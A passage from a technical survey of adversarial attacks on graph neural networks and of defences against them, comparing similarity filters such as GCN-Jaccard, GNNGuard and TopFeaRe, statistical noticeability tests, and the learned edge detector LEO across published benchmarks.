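The paper calls these values test accuracy, but they are too high for that, since GNNs normally classify only about 70 per cent of the nodes in OGBN-Arxiv correctly. They are probably relative to the model's predictions on the clean graph, in which case 0.899 would mean that about a tenth of the correct predictions were lost.

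On this reading, HAO reduced TDGIA's damage to undefended models on Cora from 10.1 to 7.1 per cent and raised its damage to defended models from 1.6 to 9.1 per cent. QUGIA did about twice as much damage as either version of TDGIA and was almost equally effective against defended and undefended models. On GRB-Citeseer, a version of Citeseer with continuous features, QUGIA did shift a small number of nodes from a homophily of about 0.9 to about 0.7.

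QUGIA's advantage comes partly from how it handles homophily and partly from querying the victim model throughout the attack, while TDGIA and AGIA rely on a surrogate. In the tests, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, which helps TDGIA and AGIA, but the victim's own outputs are still more informative. Isolating the effect of copying the target's features would require running QUGIA's search from a different starting point with the same number of queries.

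Rewiring has no equivalent of the copied node, and the existing nodes most like the target often share its class.

### When the constraint pays

An attacker often doesn't know whether the victim uses a similarity filter. Let $c$ be the damage that the constraint costs against an undefended model, $g$ the damage it gains against a filter, and $\pi$ the probability that the victim has a filter. The constraint raises the expected damage if

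$$\pi > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

For TDGIA on Cora, HAO weakens the attack by 3.0 points when there is no filter and strengthens it by 7.5 points when there is one, so it helps on average if the probability of a filter is above 29 per cent. For AGIA on Cora, HAO weakens the attack by only 0.3 points without a filter, and the threshold is 4 per cent. For TDGIA on Citeseer, the loss is 3.8 points and the gain 1.9, so the threshold is 67 per cent.

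The 2025 results give 18 such comparisons at the largest budget, from three attacks on six datasets. The threshold is below 50 per cent in 17 of them, and its median is about 22 per cent. An injection attacker who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a filter would therefore nearly always do better with HAO.

The case for a homophily constraint is weaker for rewiring attacks than for injection attacks. HAO helps injection attacks so much because a filter blocks nearly all their damage without it. Chen and colleagues found that an attack that changes existing edges still noticeably damaged filtered models without any homophily term, so a constraint has less lost damage to recover.

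Liu and colleagues measured how much limiting the change in homophily weakens attacks that change existing edges, but not how much it helps against a defence, because they tested only undefended models. On Cora, their tightest limit reduced the accuracy loss that the attack caused in a GCN by 4.2 percentage points. If the same limit increased the loss by 2 points in a model with a filter, the attacker would have to be at least 68 per cent sure that the victim had a filter for the limit to be worthwhile.

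## Defences that remove edges between unlike nodes

Attackers mostly add edges between unlike nodes, so a defender can undo much of an attack by removing such edges. The simplest filters compare the features of the nodes joined by each edge before training and remove the edge if they differ too much. Other defences compare nodes inside the GNN and give edges between unlike nodes less weight. Both kinds also remove or down-weight some genuine edges, and an attacker who knows the filter can look for damaging edges that pass it.

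### GCN-Jaccard

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed the filter now known as GCN-Jaccard in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. They had compared the neighbours of confidently classified papers in Cora-ML before and after a gradient-based attack, and found that the attack greatly increased the number of neighbours with a low Jaccard index. In one case, Nettack attacked a paper with three edges by deleting an edge to a paper with a Jaccard index of 0.113 and adding edges to two papers that shared no words with the target.

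The defence has three steps:

1. Calculate the Jaccard index of the two nodes at the ends of every edge.
2. Delete each edge whose index is below a threshold $\tau$.
3. Train a GCN on the remaining graph.

For features that are not sets of words, the defender can use another similarity measure.

In the example graph, the target $t = \{1,2,3\}$ has a Jaccard index of 0 with $q$, 0.2 with $s$ and 0.5 with $p$. A threshold of 0.1 therefore removes an edge to $q$ but keeps edges to $s$ and $p$. In the earlier two-layer calculation, replacing $b$ with $q$ moved the target's score by 1.125 towards class B. If the filter then removes the edge to $q$, the target's only remaining neighbours are $a$ and $c$, and its score ends up 0.19 further into class A than before the attack.

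However, a filter cannot restore a deleted edge. If the attacker instead replaces $a$, which has the same words as $t$, the shift is 1.5 without the filter and 0.36 after the filter removes the edge to $q$, so about a quarter of the damage remains. Rewiring therefore has a small advantage over adding edges when the defender uses a filter, provided that the deleted edge supported the right class.

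### The choice of threshold

A higher threshold removes more false edges but also more genuine ones. In the example, $\tau = 0.3$ removes the edge to $s$ as well as the one to $q$. Removing the edge to $p$ requires a threshold above 0.5, which also removes the genuine edges to $b$ and $c$.

Thresholds are low in practice. In *TopFeaRe*, a paper about a newer defence, Fan, Chen and colleagues chose the best of six thresholds for GCN-Jaccard. The table shows what each value means for two papers that contain 30 words each.

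| Threshold | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words needed to keep the edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the value used in the earlier tests of Blackknife, an edge survives if its two nodes share even one word. But a threshold only slightly above 0.1 would have deleted the edge in the Cora-ML case above, even though Wu and colleagues describe its two papers as similar.

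Because genuine edges far outnumber false ones, even an accurate filter deletes many genuine edges. Let $g$ be the share of genuine edges below the threshold and $f$ the share of false ones. If the attacker has added $\Delta$ edges to a graph with $|E|$ genuine edges, the genuine share of all deleted edges is

$$\frac{g\,|E|}{g\,|E| + f\,\Delta}.$$

Suppose the filter deletes every false edge in Cora, along with 5 per cent of the 5,069 genuine ones. If the attacker has added 253 false edges, half of the deleted edges are genuine. If the attacker has added only five edges around one target, 98 per cent of the deleted edges are genuine.

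Deleting genuine edges does not necessarily reduce accuracy, and may even help when those edges join nodes of different classes. Wu and colleagues claim that their filter stops attacks on single nodes without making the GCN less accurate. Fan and colleagues' results roughly support the claim about accuracy. On clean graphs, GCN-Jaccard was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than a plain GCN on both Cora and Cora-ML, 0.5 points more accurate on Citeseer, and 0.2 points more accurate on Amazon Photo, a network of products. These differences are within the variation between runs.

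Fan and colleagues chose each threshold based on its results and do not report how many genuine edges it removed. Their results show that a well-chosen threshold loses little accuracy, but not that a defender could find it without knowing how strong the attack is. A defender who tunes on a clean graph has little reason to choose a high threshold, because there are no false edges to remove.

### GNNGuard

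A filter can also reduce an edge's weight instead of deleting the edge. Wu and colleagues tried a version of this before settling on deletion. They let a GCN learn edge weights during training and tested it on one paper in Cora-ML. After Nettack's attack, the ordinary GCN misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. The GCN with learned edge weights classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912.

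GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik proposed in 2020, sets the weights by similarity. It compares the nodes' representations, which are the rows $h_u^{(l)}$ that the GNN has computed after $l$ layers, and repeats the comparison at each layer. In simplified form, the similarity and the resulting weight are

$$s_{uv}^{(l)} = \cos\bigl(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}\bigr), \qquad \alpha_{uv}^{(l)} = \frac{s_{uv}^{(l)}}{\sum_{w \in \mathcal N(u)} s_{uw}^{(l)}}.$$

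GNNGuard drops edges whose weight is very low. As Ngo and colleagues explain, removing different edges at each layer could make training unstable, so GNNGuard also keeps a partial memory of the previous layer's weights:

$$\omega_{uv}^{(l)} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{(l-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\alpha_{uv}^{(l)}.$$

Here $\omega_{uv}^{(l)}$ is the weight the layer uses, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight it keeps.

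Suppose the attacker again replaces $b$. In the first layer, the representations are the raw features, and the cosines of $t$ with $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $2/3$. An edge to $q$ gets a weight of 0, while the edges to $a$ and $c$ get 0.6 and 0.4. An edge to $s$ gets 0.17, half of the $1/3$ it would get if all three neighbours were weighted equally. An edge to $p$ gets 0.29, the same as the edge to the genuine neighbour $c$.

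Unlike GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard can distinguish $p$ from the harmless paper $r$, because its second layer also uses information from their neighbours. If the first layer takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours, as in the two-layer calculation, the cosine between $t$ and $p$ is 0.72, compared with about 0.95 for both $a$ and $c$. If the attacker had used $r$, which belongs to class A, the cosine would be 0.98. The weight of $p$ would still fall only to 0.27, so most of its influence would remain unless GNNGuard dropped the edge.

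### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who expects GCN-Jaccard can apply the same test in advance. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph without access to the victim's parameters, its training data or the true labels. The attack adds no edge whose Jaccard index is below a threshold $\eta$, since a filter could easily delete it. If $\eta$ is at least as high as the defender's $\tau$, the defence keeps every added edge.

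How much damage the attacker gives up depends on the threshold. In the example, an attacker who knows that $\tau$ is 0.1 chooses $s$ instead of $q$ and keeps 78 per cent of the damage (a shift of 0.875 instead of 1.125). With $\tau$ at 0.3, the attacker has to use $p$ and keeps 56 per cent.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) examined the edges chosen by adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence. The filter in GCN-Jaccard forced these attacks to choose edges between nodes with some words in common (a non-zero Jaccard index), but the label homophily of those edges was the same as in attacks on an undefended GCN. The paper concludes that the Jaccard index is unsuitable for filtering out edges between classes. This is unsurprising at a threshold of 0.01, since papers on different topics often share at least one word.

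### The 2026 benchmark on homophilous graphs

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 tests both filters against attackers who mostly do not know the defence. It covers seven attacks, four undefended GNNs and nine defended ones on six graphs. Ngo and colleagues split most of the graphs into training, validation and test nodes in five different ways, with three runs per split. They tuned every model on clean data before attacking it. In total they trained models 453,461 times, including 354,501 times for tuning.

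The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after a single edge change, averaged over the seven attacks. Each cell lists evasion first and poisoning second. The GCN figures are averages of the benchmark's results for the individual attacks.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7 / 29.4 | 20.8 / 24.0 | 7.4 / 8.2 |
| Citeseer | 25.4 / 29.9 | 19.6 / 26.7 | 3.9 / 4.5 |
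| Pubmed | 30.6 / 30.3 | 28.5 / 29.0 | 3.8 / 5.1 |

GCN-Jaccard prevented only about a fifth of the evasion attacks that succeeded against undefended models on Cora and Citeseer, and hardly any on Pubmed, although these attacks were not designed to get past it. On Pubmed, with five edge changes, its average misclassification rate was 50.9 per cent, close to the 52.2 per cent average of the four undefended models. Pubmed has only 500 word features, so even unrelated papers may share enough words to pass a low similarity threshold.

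The weak result may partly reflect how Ngo and colleagues set up the filter, since tuning on clean data could have favoured a low threshold. GCN-Jaccard removes edges whose index falls below the threshold, but they describe it as removing those above. This is probably a slip in the text, because a filter that worked that way would delete the edges between the most similar nodes.

GNNGuard was the most effective defence in the benchmark on these graphs. Its average misclassification rate rose from 5.5 per cent with one edge change to 17.6 per cent with five. A low rate does not prove that a model is useful, because a network that ignores edges would have a rate of zero against every edge attack but would be much less accurate on the clean graph.

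Nettack was the strongest attack both on undefended models, with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven, and against GCN-Jaccard, where it averaged 1.96 and GOttack came second with 2.40. Against GNNGuard, no attack was consistently best. SGA, a gradient-based attack that searches only a small part of the graph around the target, most often led on Cora, Nettack on Citeseer and PR-BCD on Pubmed. The gaps between attacks were often smaller than the variation between runs. For example, with one edge change on Cora after training, the seven attacks had success rates of 6.3 to 8.4 per cent, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 5.0 points.

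### A nearly random attack

Ngo and colleagues' simple baseline, L¹D-RND, decides at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that are not neighbours of the target and connects the target to the one with the most edges. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one whose feature values, added to those of its own neighbours, have the largest total. L¹D-RND did more damage than a purely random attack in 84 per cent of the settings tested.

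On homophilous graphs, L¹D-RND was the weakest attack against undefended models and ranked last in every test against GCN-Jaccard. But against GNNGuard on Pubmed, with one edge change after training, it caused 6.5 per cent of targets to be misclassified, compared with 2.5 to 4.3 per cent for the six other attacks. Against the undefended GCN on the same graph, it caused only 10.9 per cent to be misclassified, compared with 29.6 to 35.9 per cent for the others.

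Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences designed against optimised attacks may not handle simpler changes. A similarity filter has a more specific problem with L¹D-RND. The other attacks mostly add edges between unlike nodes, which the filter is designed to catch, but L¹D-RND uses about half its budget on deletions, which the filter cannot undo. It also doesn't choose new neighbours to be unlike the target, so more of them may pass the filter.

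L¹D-RND did even better against GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered versions of the data, and was the strongest attack in 26 of 30 tests. Testing a defence only with attacks optimised against an undefended GCN can therefore make it look stronger than it is.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Most of the attackers in the benchmark used the same surrogate model regardless of the defence. Ngo and colleagues also tested a version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, and reported only marginal differences from the ordinary version. The tables for this comparison cover 1,500 of the 98,960 runs used to evaluate attacks.

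This is weak evidence that knowing the defence doesn't help, because Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark didn't cover attacks tailored to how a particular defence works. The low rates for GNNGuard therefore apply to attackers who don't choose edges with its similarity weights in mind.

### Heterophilous graphs

In a heterophilous graph, a filter that assumes neighbours are alike can remove most of the edges a GNN needs. The benchmark's two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, consist of Wikipedia pages and the links between them. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge. The attacks failed because the model no longer used the graph, and its misclassification rate was zero for every attack and budget.

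Ngo and colleagues interpret low rates on these graphs in two ways. In the main text, they say that defences are more effective there than on homophilous graphs, but in an appendix they treat the same low rates as a sign that similarity-based defences have collapsed. For GNNGuard on Chameleon, the second reading is clearly better. For other defences, the rates alone cannot show which reading is right, because a model that ignores misleading edges can have the same rate as one that ignores all edges.

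GNNGuard gave less protection on Squirrel. With one edge change, its average misclassification rate was 31.4 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent for an undefended GCN under evasion. GNNGuard's rate and standard deviation are identical for evasion and poisoning, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. The benchmark has no results for GCN-Jaccard on either graph because of an implementation error.

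RUNG, another defence that down-weights or removes edges between nodes with large feature differences, averaged only 1.7 per cent on Squirrel and 1.3 per cent on Chameleon under evasion. When trained on the altered graph, RUNG averaged 13.6 and 12.3 per cent, while GRAND averaged 9.5 and 4.8 per cent.

The ranking of attacks on undefended models also changed. Nettack fell to an average rank of 5.48, while FGA rose to first with 1.92 and L¹D-RND to second with 2.33. On Squirrel, one edge change by Nettack misled a GCN on only 1.9 per cent of targets, compared with 69.9 per cent for PR-BCD. The degree of the new neighbours may be one reason. L¹D-RND connects targets to nodes with many edges, which can be harmful in heterophilous graphs according to a theorem by Zhu and colleagues. In their tests, however, Nettack chose nodes with very few edges.

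### TopFeaRe

Fan and colleagues' own defence, presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, combines feature similarity with closeness in the graph. It builds on the finding that Metattack makes linked nodes less alike, which reduces what the paper calls feature smoothness. TopFeaRe gives each pair of nodes the score

$$S(u,v) = 0.3\,J(N_2(u), N_2(v)) + 0.7\cos(x_u, x_v),$$

where $N_2(u)$ is the set of nodes within two steps of $u$ and $J$ is the Jaccard index of the two sets. The defender removes the edges with the lowest scores first. After each removal, a second test decides whether to restore the edge.

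That test comes from a model of the graph as a dynamical system, in which an attack disturbs the system and the defender tries to return it to a stable state. In practice, it depends on two sums for each node, and a removal stands if either sum rises. With $K_u$ neighbours and a total feature difference of $F_u$ between $u$ and those neighbours, the sums as defined are

$$K_u \cdot \frac{1}{K_u} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad K_u \cdot \frac{1}{F_u} = \frac{K_u}{F_u}.$$

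Removing a neighbour of $u$ can never raise the first sum. It raises the second, feature-based sum exactly when that neighbour differs from $u$ by more than the average neighbour does. Taken literally, the stability test therefore keeps a deletion when the removed neighbour is less similar to $u$ than average. However, Fan and colleagues' code must compute something different, because they report that using both sums works much better than using the second alone. On Cora-ML, after Metattack had changed edges equal to 25 per cent of the total, accuracy was 79.2 per cent with both sums and 63.1 per cent with only the second.

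The defender still has to decide how many edges to remove. Fan and colleagues criticise earlier filters for relying on preset thresholds, but TopFeaRe also stops at a preset share of its list. They tried six limits, from 1 to 25 per cent of the list, and chose the best.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent on the clean graph and after Metattack with a budget of 25 per cent of the edges.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | TopFeaRe |
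|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 85.1 → 56.7 | 84.2 → 59.2 | 85.2 → 79.2 |
| Cora | 83.0 → 44.0 | 82.2 → 64.9 | 83.3 → 75.2 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 → 45.6 | 72.6 → 59.6 | 72.6 → 66.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 92.2 → 61.1 | 92.3 → 65.0 | 92.4 → 68.5 |

Under attack, TopFeaRe was much more accurate than GCN-Jaccard on the three citation graphs, and it lost no accuracy on clean data. On Pubmed, the same attack reduced accuracy from 88.2 to 81.8 per cent with TopFeaRe and from 86.9 to 44.5 per cent with GCN-Jaccard. The table omits Pubmed because the paper gives identical figures there for a plain GCN and another model.

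A budget of 25 per cent is very large, and TopFeaRe's advantage is smaller at lower budgets. With 5 per cent of edges changed, its lead over GCN-Jaccard was 4.0 points on Cora-ML, 2.1 on Cora and 0.6 on Citeseer. Under the DICE attack on Citeseer at that budget, TopFeaRe was 0.6 points worse than GCN-Jaccard.

The test against Nettack provides little evidence of how well the defence works against attacks on single nodes. Fan and colleagues chose only targets with more than ten edges, and five changes lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy on them from 83.4 to 83.0 per cent, so there was almost no damage for a defence to prevent.

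None of the four attacks used knowledge of TopFeaRe, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to manipulate the stable state it relies on. Such an attacker could also exploit a weakness in the score itself. Once an edge joins two nodes, each one's neighbours lie within two steps of the other, so a false edge creates some of the overlap that makes it look genuine.

Suppose the attacker in the example replaces $b$ with $p$, and the two other neighbours of $p$ have no edges to anyone else. The sets around $t$ and $p$ then have a Jaccard index of $4/6$, and the false edge scores $0.3 \cdot 0.67 + 0.7 \cdot 0.67 = 0.67$. The genuine edge from $t$ to $c$ has the same cosine but a Jaccard index of only $2/6$, so it scores 0.57. TopFeaRe would therefore consider removing the genuine edge before the false one. An edge to $q$ would score 0.2, so TopFeaRe would still consider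 removing it before either of them.

Fan and colleagues did not test heterophilous graphs, where both the cosine term and the preference for similar neighbours could lead the defender to remove useful edges. All the filters above use a fixed similarity rule, whereas other defenders learn to score edges by training a model on examples of genuine and false ones.

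## Statistical tests and learned detectors

Similarity filters compare the two ends of each edge. Many attack papers instead measure imperceptibility with a statistical test that compares a property of all nodes, such as their degrees, before and after the attack. Attackers can easily pass the usual tests, so researchers have begun to train detectors that score individual edges. An attack can also pass a test yet add so much false evidence that the target's most likely class actually changes.

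### The likelihood-ratio test on degrees

In many real networks, the share of nodes with $x$ edges falls roughly as a power of $x$, so that $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$. Zügner and colleagues use this pattern to limit the changes that Nettack may make. They estimate the exponent of a graph $G$ as

$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + |D_G|\left[\sum_{d_i \in D_G} \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1},$$

where $D_G$ lists the degrees of all nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ edges. The attacker fits one curve to the original degrees, one to the altered degrees and one to both sets pooled. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under its own fitted curve, the test statistic is

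$$\Lambda = 2\bigl[\ell(D_G) + \ell(D_{G'}) - \ell(D_G \cup D_{G'})\bigr].$$

The null hypothesis is that both sets of degrees come from the same power law. $\Lambda$ is close to zero when two separate curves fit little better than a shared one, and a large value leads to rejection of the null hypothesis. The threshold is 3.84 at the usual 5 per cent level. Zügner and colleagues used a much stricter threshold of about 0.004, which would reject 95 per cent of sample pairs drawn from the same distribution.

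Some changes to node degrees pass even this strict threshold, because $\Lambda$ depends only on the number of degrees and the sum of their logarithms. For example, if an attack turned two nodes with two and eight edges into two nodes with four edges each, $\Lambda$ would stay at zero, because $2 \cdot 8 = 4 \cdot 4$.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not assume a power law. Let $F(x)$ be the share of nodes whose value is at most $x$ in the original graph, and $F'(x)$ the same share in the altered graph. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

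$$D = \max_x |F(x) - F'(x)|.$$

For two graphs with $n$ nodes each, the test rejects at the 5 per cent level if $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. For Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, this threshold is 3.7 per cent, so about 100 nodes have to cross the same value before the test rejects. Five rewirings around one target change the degrees of at most ten other nodes, so the test on degrees cannot detect them.

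Hussain and colleagues apply the test to degrees and to clustering coefficients, and call an attack unnoticeable if neither test rejects the null hypothesis. Clustering matters because false edges often join nodes with no neighbours in common. A node with two linked neighbours has a clustering coefficient of 1, and adding a third neighbour linked to neither of them lowers it to $1/3$. Jo and colleagues also include a KS test on node-centric homophily.

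In larger graphs, the test rejects when a smaller share of nodes has changed. For Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes, the limit is 1.37 per cent. Structack with a budget of 0.3 per cent of the edges adds about 133 edges between 266 nodes. If each of these nodes had one edge before, the share of nodes with a single edge falls by 1.35 percentage points, just within the limit. At 0.4 per cent, it falls by 1.8 points and the test rejects. Hussain and colleagues likewise found that 0.3 per cent was the largest budget at which Structack passed on Pubmed. PGD's largest passing budget on Pubmed was 0.4 per cent, far below its largest on Cora.

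### What a rejection means

A rejection at the 5 per cent level means that a difference this large would be rare if both sets of values were independent samples from one distribution. The difference may not come from an attack, since a citation network's degrees also change when researchers publish new papers. Two graphs can also pass the test and still differ.

The samples are not independent, because the altered graph is a copy of the original with a few changes. The usual threshold allows for the chance differences between two independent samples. Here, the changes cause the entire difference, so that threshold is very lenient.

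The tests also require the original graph, and a defender who has it could find every changed edge by comparing the two edge lists. The tests are therefore more useful to attackers for limiting their own changes than to defenders for detecting an attack.

### An attack that passes the tests

Jo and colleagues, in their paper for the 2025 KDD conference, examined how much these tests restrict an attacker. They used the likelihood-ratio test on degrees and the KS test on degrees, clustering and node-centric homophily. Their adaptive attack has two steps:

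1. Run an ordinary attack with four times the intended budget, ignoring noticeability, to obtain a set of candidate edges.
2. Starting from the clean graph, repeatedly add the candidate that gives the lowest value of the chosen measure, until the intended budget runs out.

With a budget of 8 per cent of Cora's 5,278 edges, for example, the attacker adds about 422 edges from about 1,690 candidates.

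Jo and colleagues tried this with PGD on Cora, with budgets from 4 to 20 per cent. Compared with the ordinary attack, noticeability fell by 64 to 100 per cent depending on the measure, and by at least 97 per cent for three of the four measures. The attack lost at most 2 percentage points of its effect on accuracy. It became slightly stronger when the attacker minimised the clustering measure or the likelihood-ratio measure. This can happen because PGD only approximates the best set of edges, so another selection from a larger pool can do more damage.

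The KS test is easy to pass because it measures only the largest gap between the two cumulative degree distributions. If an attacker adds one edge to each of 100 nodes in Cora, and all 100 had one edge before, the gap is 3.7 per cent. If the 100 nodes were instead spread evenly over degrees one to ten, the gap is only 0.37 per cent at each of those degrees, although just as many nodes have changed degree.

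In another experiment, Jo and colleagues fixed a pool of candidate edges equal in number to 20 per cent of Cora's edges and added them one at a time, always choosing the least noticeable. The scores stayed close to zero until the attack had changed 5 to 12 per cent of the edges. None of the four tests rejected the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level until more than 10 per cent had changed.

The later rise in the scores is partly due to the set-up, in which the attacker gradually runs out of inconspicuous candidates and must finally use the whole pool. The result for the likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply to Nettack's own limit, which is nearly a thousand times lower than the usual threshold. Each adaptive attack minimised only one measure, so these experiments do not establish that an attacker can pass all four tests together as easily.

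### HideNSeek

Jo and colleagues argue that attackers should be able to evade a good measure only by doing less damage, and that the measure should respond even to a few false edges. They propose HideNSeek, which scores every edge and measures how well the scores separate genuine edges from false ones.

The scores come from a trained model called LEO, short for "learnable edge scorer". It has three parts. One is an ordinary GNN. Another is a GNN that first infers a graph of its own, so that it relies less on edges the attacker may have added. The last compares the two nodes directly, for instance by the cosine similarity of their features. Each part $m$ gives a pair of nodes a score $s_m$ and a weight $a_m$, and the final score is

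$$f(u,v) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} a_m(u,v)\,s_m(u,v), \qquad \sum_m a_m(u,v) = 1.$$

Because the weights vary from pair to pair, LEO can rely on feature similarity for some edges and on graph structure for others.

LEO trains on the altered graph and doesn't need a clean copy or examples of attacks. It uses the existing edges as positive examples and an equal number of random unlinked node pairs as negative ones. Some of the positive examples are false edges, so in each round LEO drops the positive examples with the lowest scores and trains on the rest.

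HideNSeek summarizes the scores as one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random genuine edge has a higher score than a random false one. If four genuine edges score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and two false edges score 0.7 and 0.3, the genuine edge has the higher score in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation, so a higher AUROC means a more noticeable attack.

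Calculating the AUROC requires knowing which edges are false, so a defender facing a real attack has the edge scores but not the final measure. Rewiring deletes one edge and adds another, but HideNSeek counts only the added edge as false. The deleted edge still counts as genuine, so if LEO gives it a low score, the deletion makes the attack look less noticeable. HideNSeek is undefined for an attack that only deletes edges.

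### How well LEO detects false edges

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring edges, using five attacks on six graphs. Each attack had a budget of 10 per cent of the edges. LEO had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 cases they could test. The table shows part of the results. The homophily model is a simple classifier that uses only node-centric homophily, and the degree model is one that uses only node degrees. Chameleon is a heterophilous graph.

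| Attack | Cora: cosine | Cora: homophily model | Cora: LEO | Chameleon: cosine | Chameleon: degree model | Chameleon: LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| DICE | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| PGD | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Structack | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Metattack | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

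On Cora, cosine similarity between an edge's endpoints identified false edges considerably better than node-centric homophily. A simple similarity check can therefore still expose an attacker who keeps each node's homophily stable but ignores the similarity of individual edges. On Citeseer under Metattack, cosine similarity alone came close to LEO, scoring 0.886 to LEO's 0.893.

Feature similarity was nearly useless on the heterophilous graphs. On Squirrel, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52, close to chance. LEO lost to simpler models based on degrees, clustering or overall graph structure in five cases. Four of these were also on Chameleon and Squirrel, and three of the five were under PGD.

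A defender may have to check many genuine edges even when a detector has a high AUROC. Under PGD on Cora, LEO's AUROC of 0.874 means that, on average, 12.6 per cent of genuine edges, or about 665, look more suspicious than a given false edge. If the attacker had added only five edges and LEO ranked them equally well, the defender would have to check hundreds of genuine citations to find them.

LEO can still be useful as a filter. When Jo and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring edges before training, accuracy improved for a GCN and for two GNNs designed to resist attacks. Accuracy was up to 12.4 per cent higher than with the best competing filter, which removed the same number of edges.

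### Attackers who know about LEO

Jo and colleagues tested how easily an attacker can evade HideNSeek. They generated false edges with PGD, added them either in random order or in an order chosen to keep its noticeability score low, and compared noticeability at equal accuracy. The "bypassable rate" is the share of noticeability that the attacker avoids by choosing the order.

HideNSeek had the lowest rate on all six graphs. Jo and colleagues describe it as 0.38 to 5.75 times "less bypassable" than the next-best measure. This probably means that the next-best rate was 1.38 to 6.75 times as high, since they also report an 85 per cent reduction for LastFMAsia, a social network, which matches the upper figure. HideNSeek's rate would then be 15 to 72 per cent of the next-best rate. It forces more of a trade-off than the older measures do, but the improvement is modest on some graphs.

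At a budget of 2 per cent, HideNSeek's score was clearly raised while the four older measures stayed close to zero. This comparison favours HideNSeek, because an AUROC measures how different the false edges are regardless of their number, whereas a KS statistic has to be small when few nodes have changed.

The order test is also mild, because both attackers end up with the same edges, which PGD chose without regard to LEO. A stronger attacker could search the whole graph for damaging edges with high LEO scores. Jo and colleagues say that generating new edges for every budget took too much computing time.

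LEO trains on no attacks, so all five attacks in the detection test were new to it. But its negative examples are random pairs of nodes, which are mostly dissimilar in a homophilous graph. An attacker who ranks candidate edges by feature similarity can add only edges between similar nodes. These edges resemble plausible links, so they would probably be harder for LEO to detect. This is the most relevant case for imperceptible rewiring, but the test does not cover it, because none of the five attacks restricts its new edges to similar nodes.

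### Detectors trained on attacks

*GPromptShield* (2026), a paper on defending graph models adapted to new tasks, gives a general reason why adaptive attacks succeed. Most defences rely on one property, such as low homophily, to separate false edges from genuine ones, and an attacker can add the same property as a constraint. The paper describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who generate false edges with an attack and train a detector to recognise edges that do not fit the original graph. Such a detector can combine several properties, but its training examples still come from a particular attack method.

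*Blackknife* tests its attack against an independent detector of this general kind. The attack had trained against its own structural classifier but not against this detector, which reduced its ASR on the HGT model to 64.7 per cent on ACM, 51.0 per cent on DBLP and 44.8 per cent on IMDB. The detector prevented about a quarter of the successful attacks, far more than pruning did on ACM and DBLP.

GHAttack did much worse, with an ASR of 6 to 9 per cent against the detector. Training against one classifier may have helped Blackknife evade another, but the two attacks differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

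A detector can also force the trade-off that Jo and colleagues look for. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) studies models trained once for use on many graphs. Its detector measures how typical an input is of clean data, and its adaptive attack includes a penalty for straying from what is typical. Against one model, GraphAny, the penalty reduced attack success from 37 to 1 per cent, while the detector's AUROC was still 0.74.

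The detector in that paper flags inputs that are either too typical or not typical enough, because the penalty can push the attack too far. A defender measuring homophily could do the same to catch attackers who treat higher similarity as always better. In the same paper, narrower detectors failed against an attack on another model, where AUROC fell as low as 0.54 while 66 per cent of attacks succeeded. These results concern a different kind of detector from LEO, so they show only that forcing a trade-off is possible.

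### Attacks that left homophily almost unchanged

Two papers checked the homophily of their attacked graphs and found little that a defender could detect. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked models in which every node can draw on every other node, not only its neighbours. In one set of tests, the models classified news stories as real or fake from graphs of the users who spread them, and the attacker added users from other graphs in the dataset.

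Foth and colleagues compared node-centric homophily in the training graphs, the clean test graphs and graphs attacked with budgets of 5 and 25 per cent, and found no significant shift towards lower values. With a budget of 10 per cent, the attack reduced Graphormer's accuracy on one dataset from 98 to 38 per cent, while random additions reduced it to 61.5 per cent.

Foth and colleagues were not surprised that homophily stayed stable, because the new nodes were real users whose features the attacker did not change. For most models, larger budgets raised homophily. A defender who removed nodes with lower homophily than any in the training data would have caught nothing, but a KS test also detects upward shifts. The paper plots the distributions but does not report the result of such a test.

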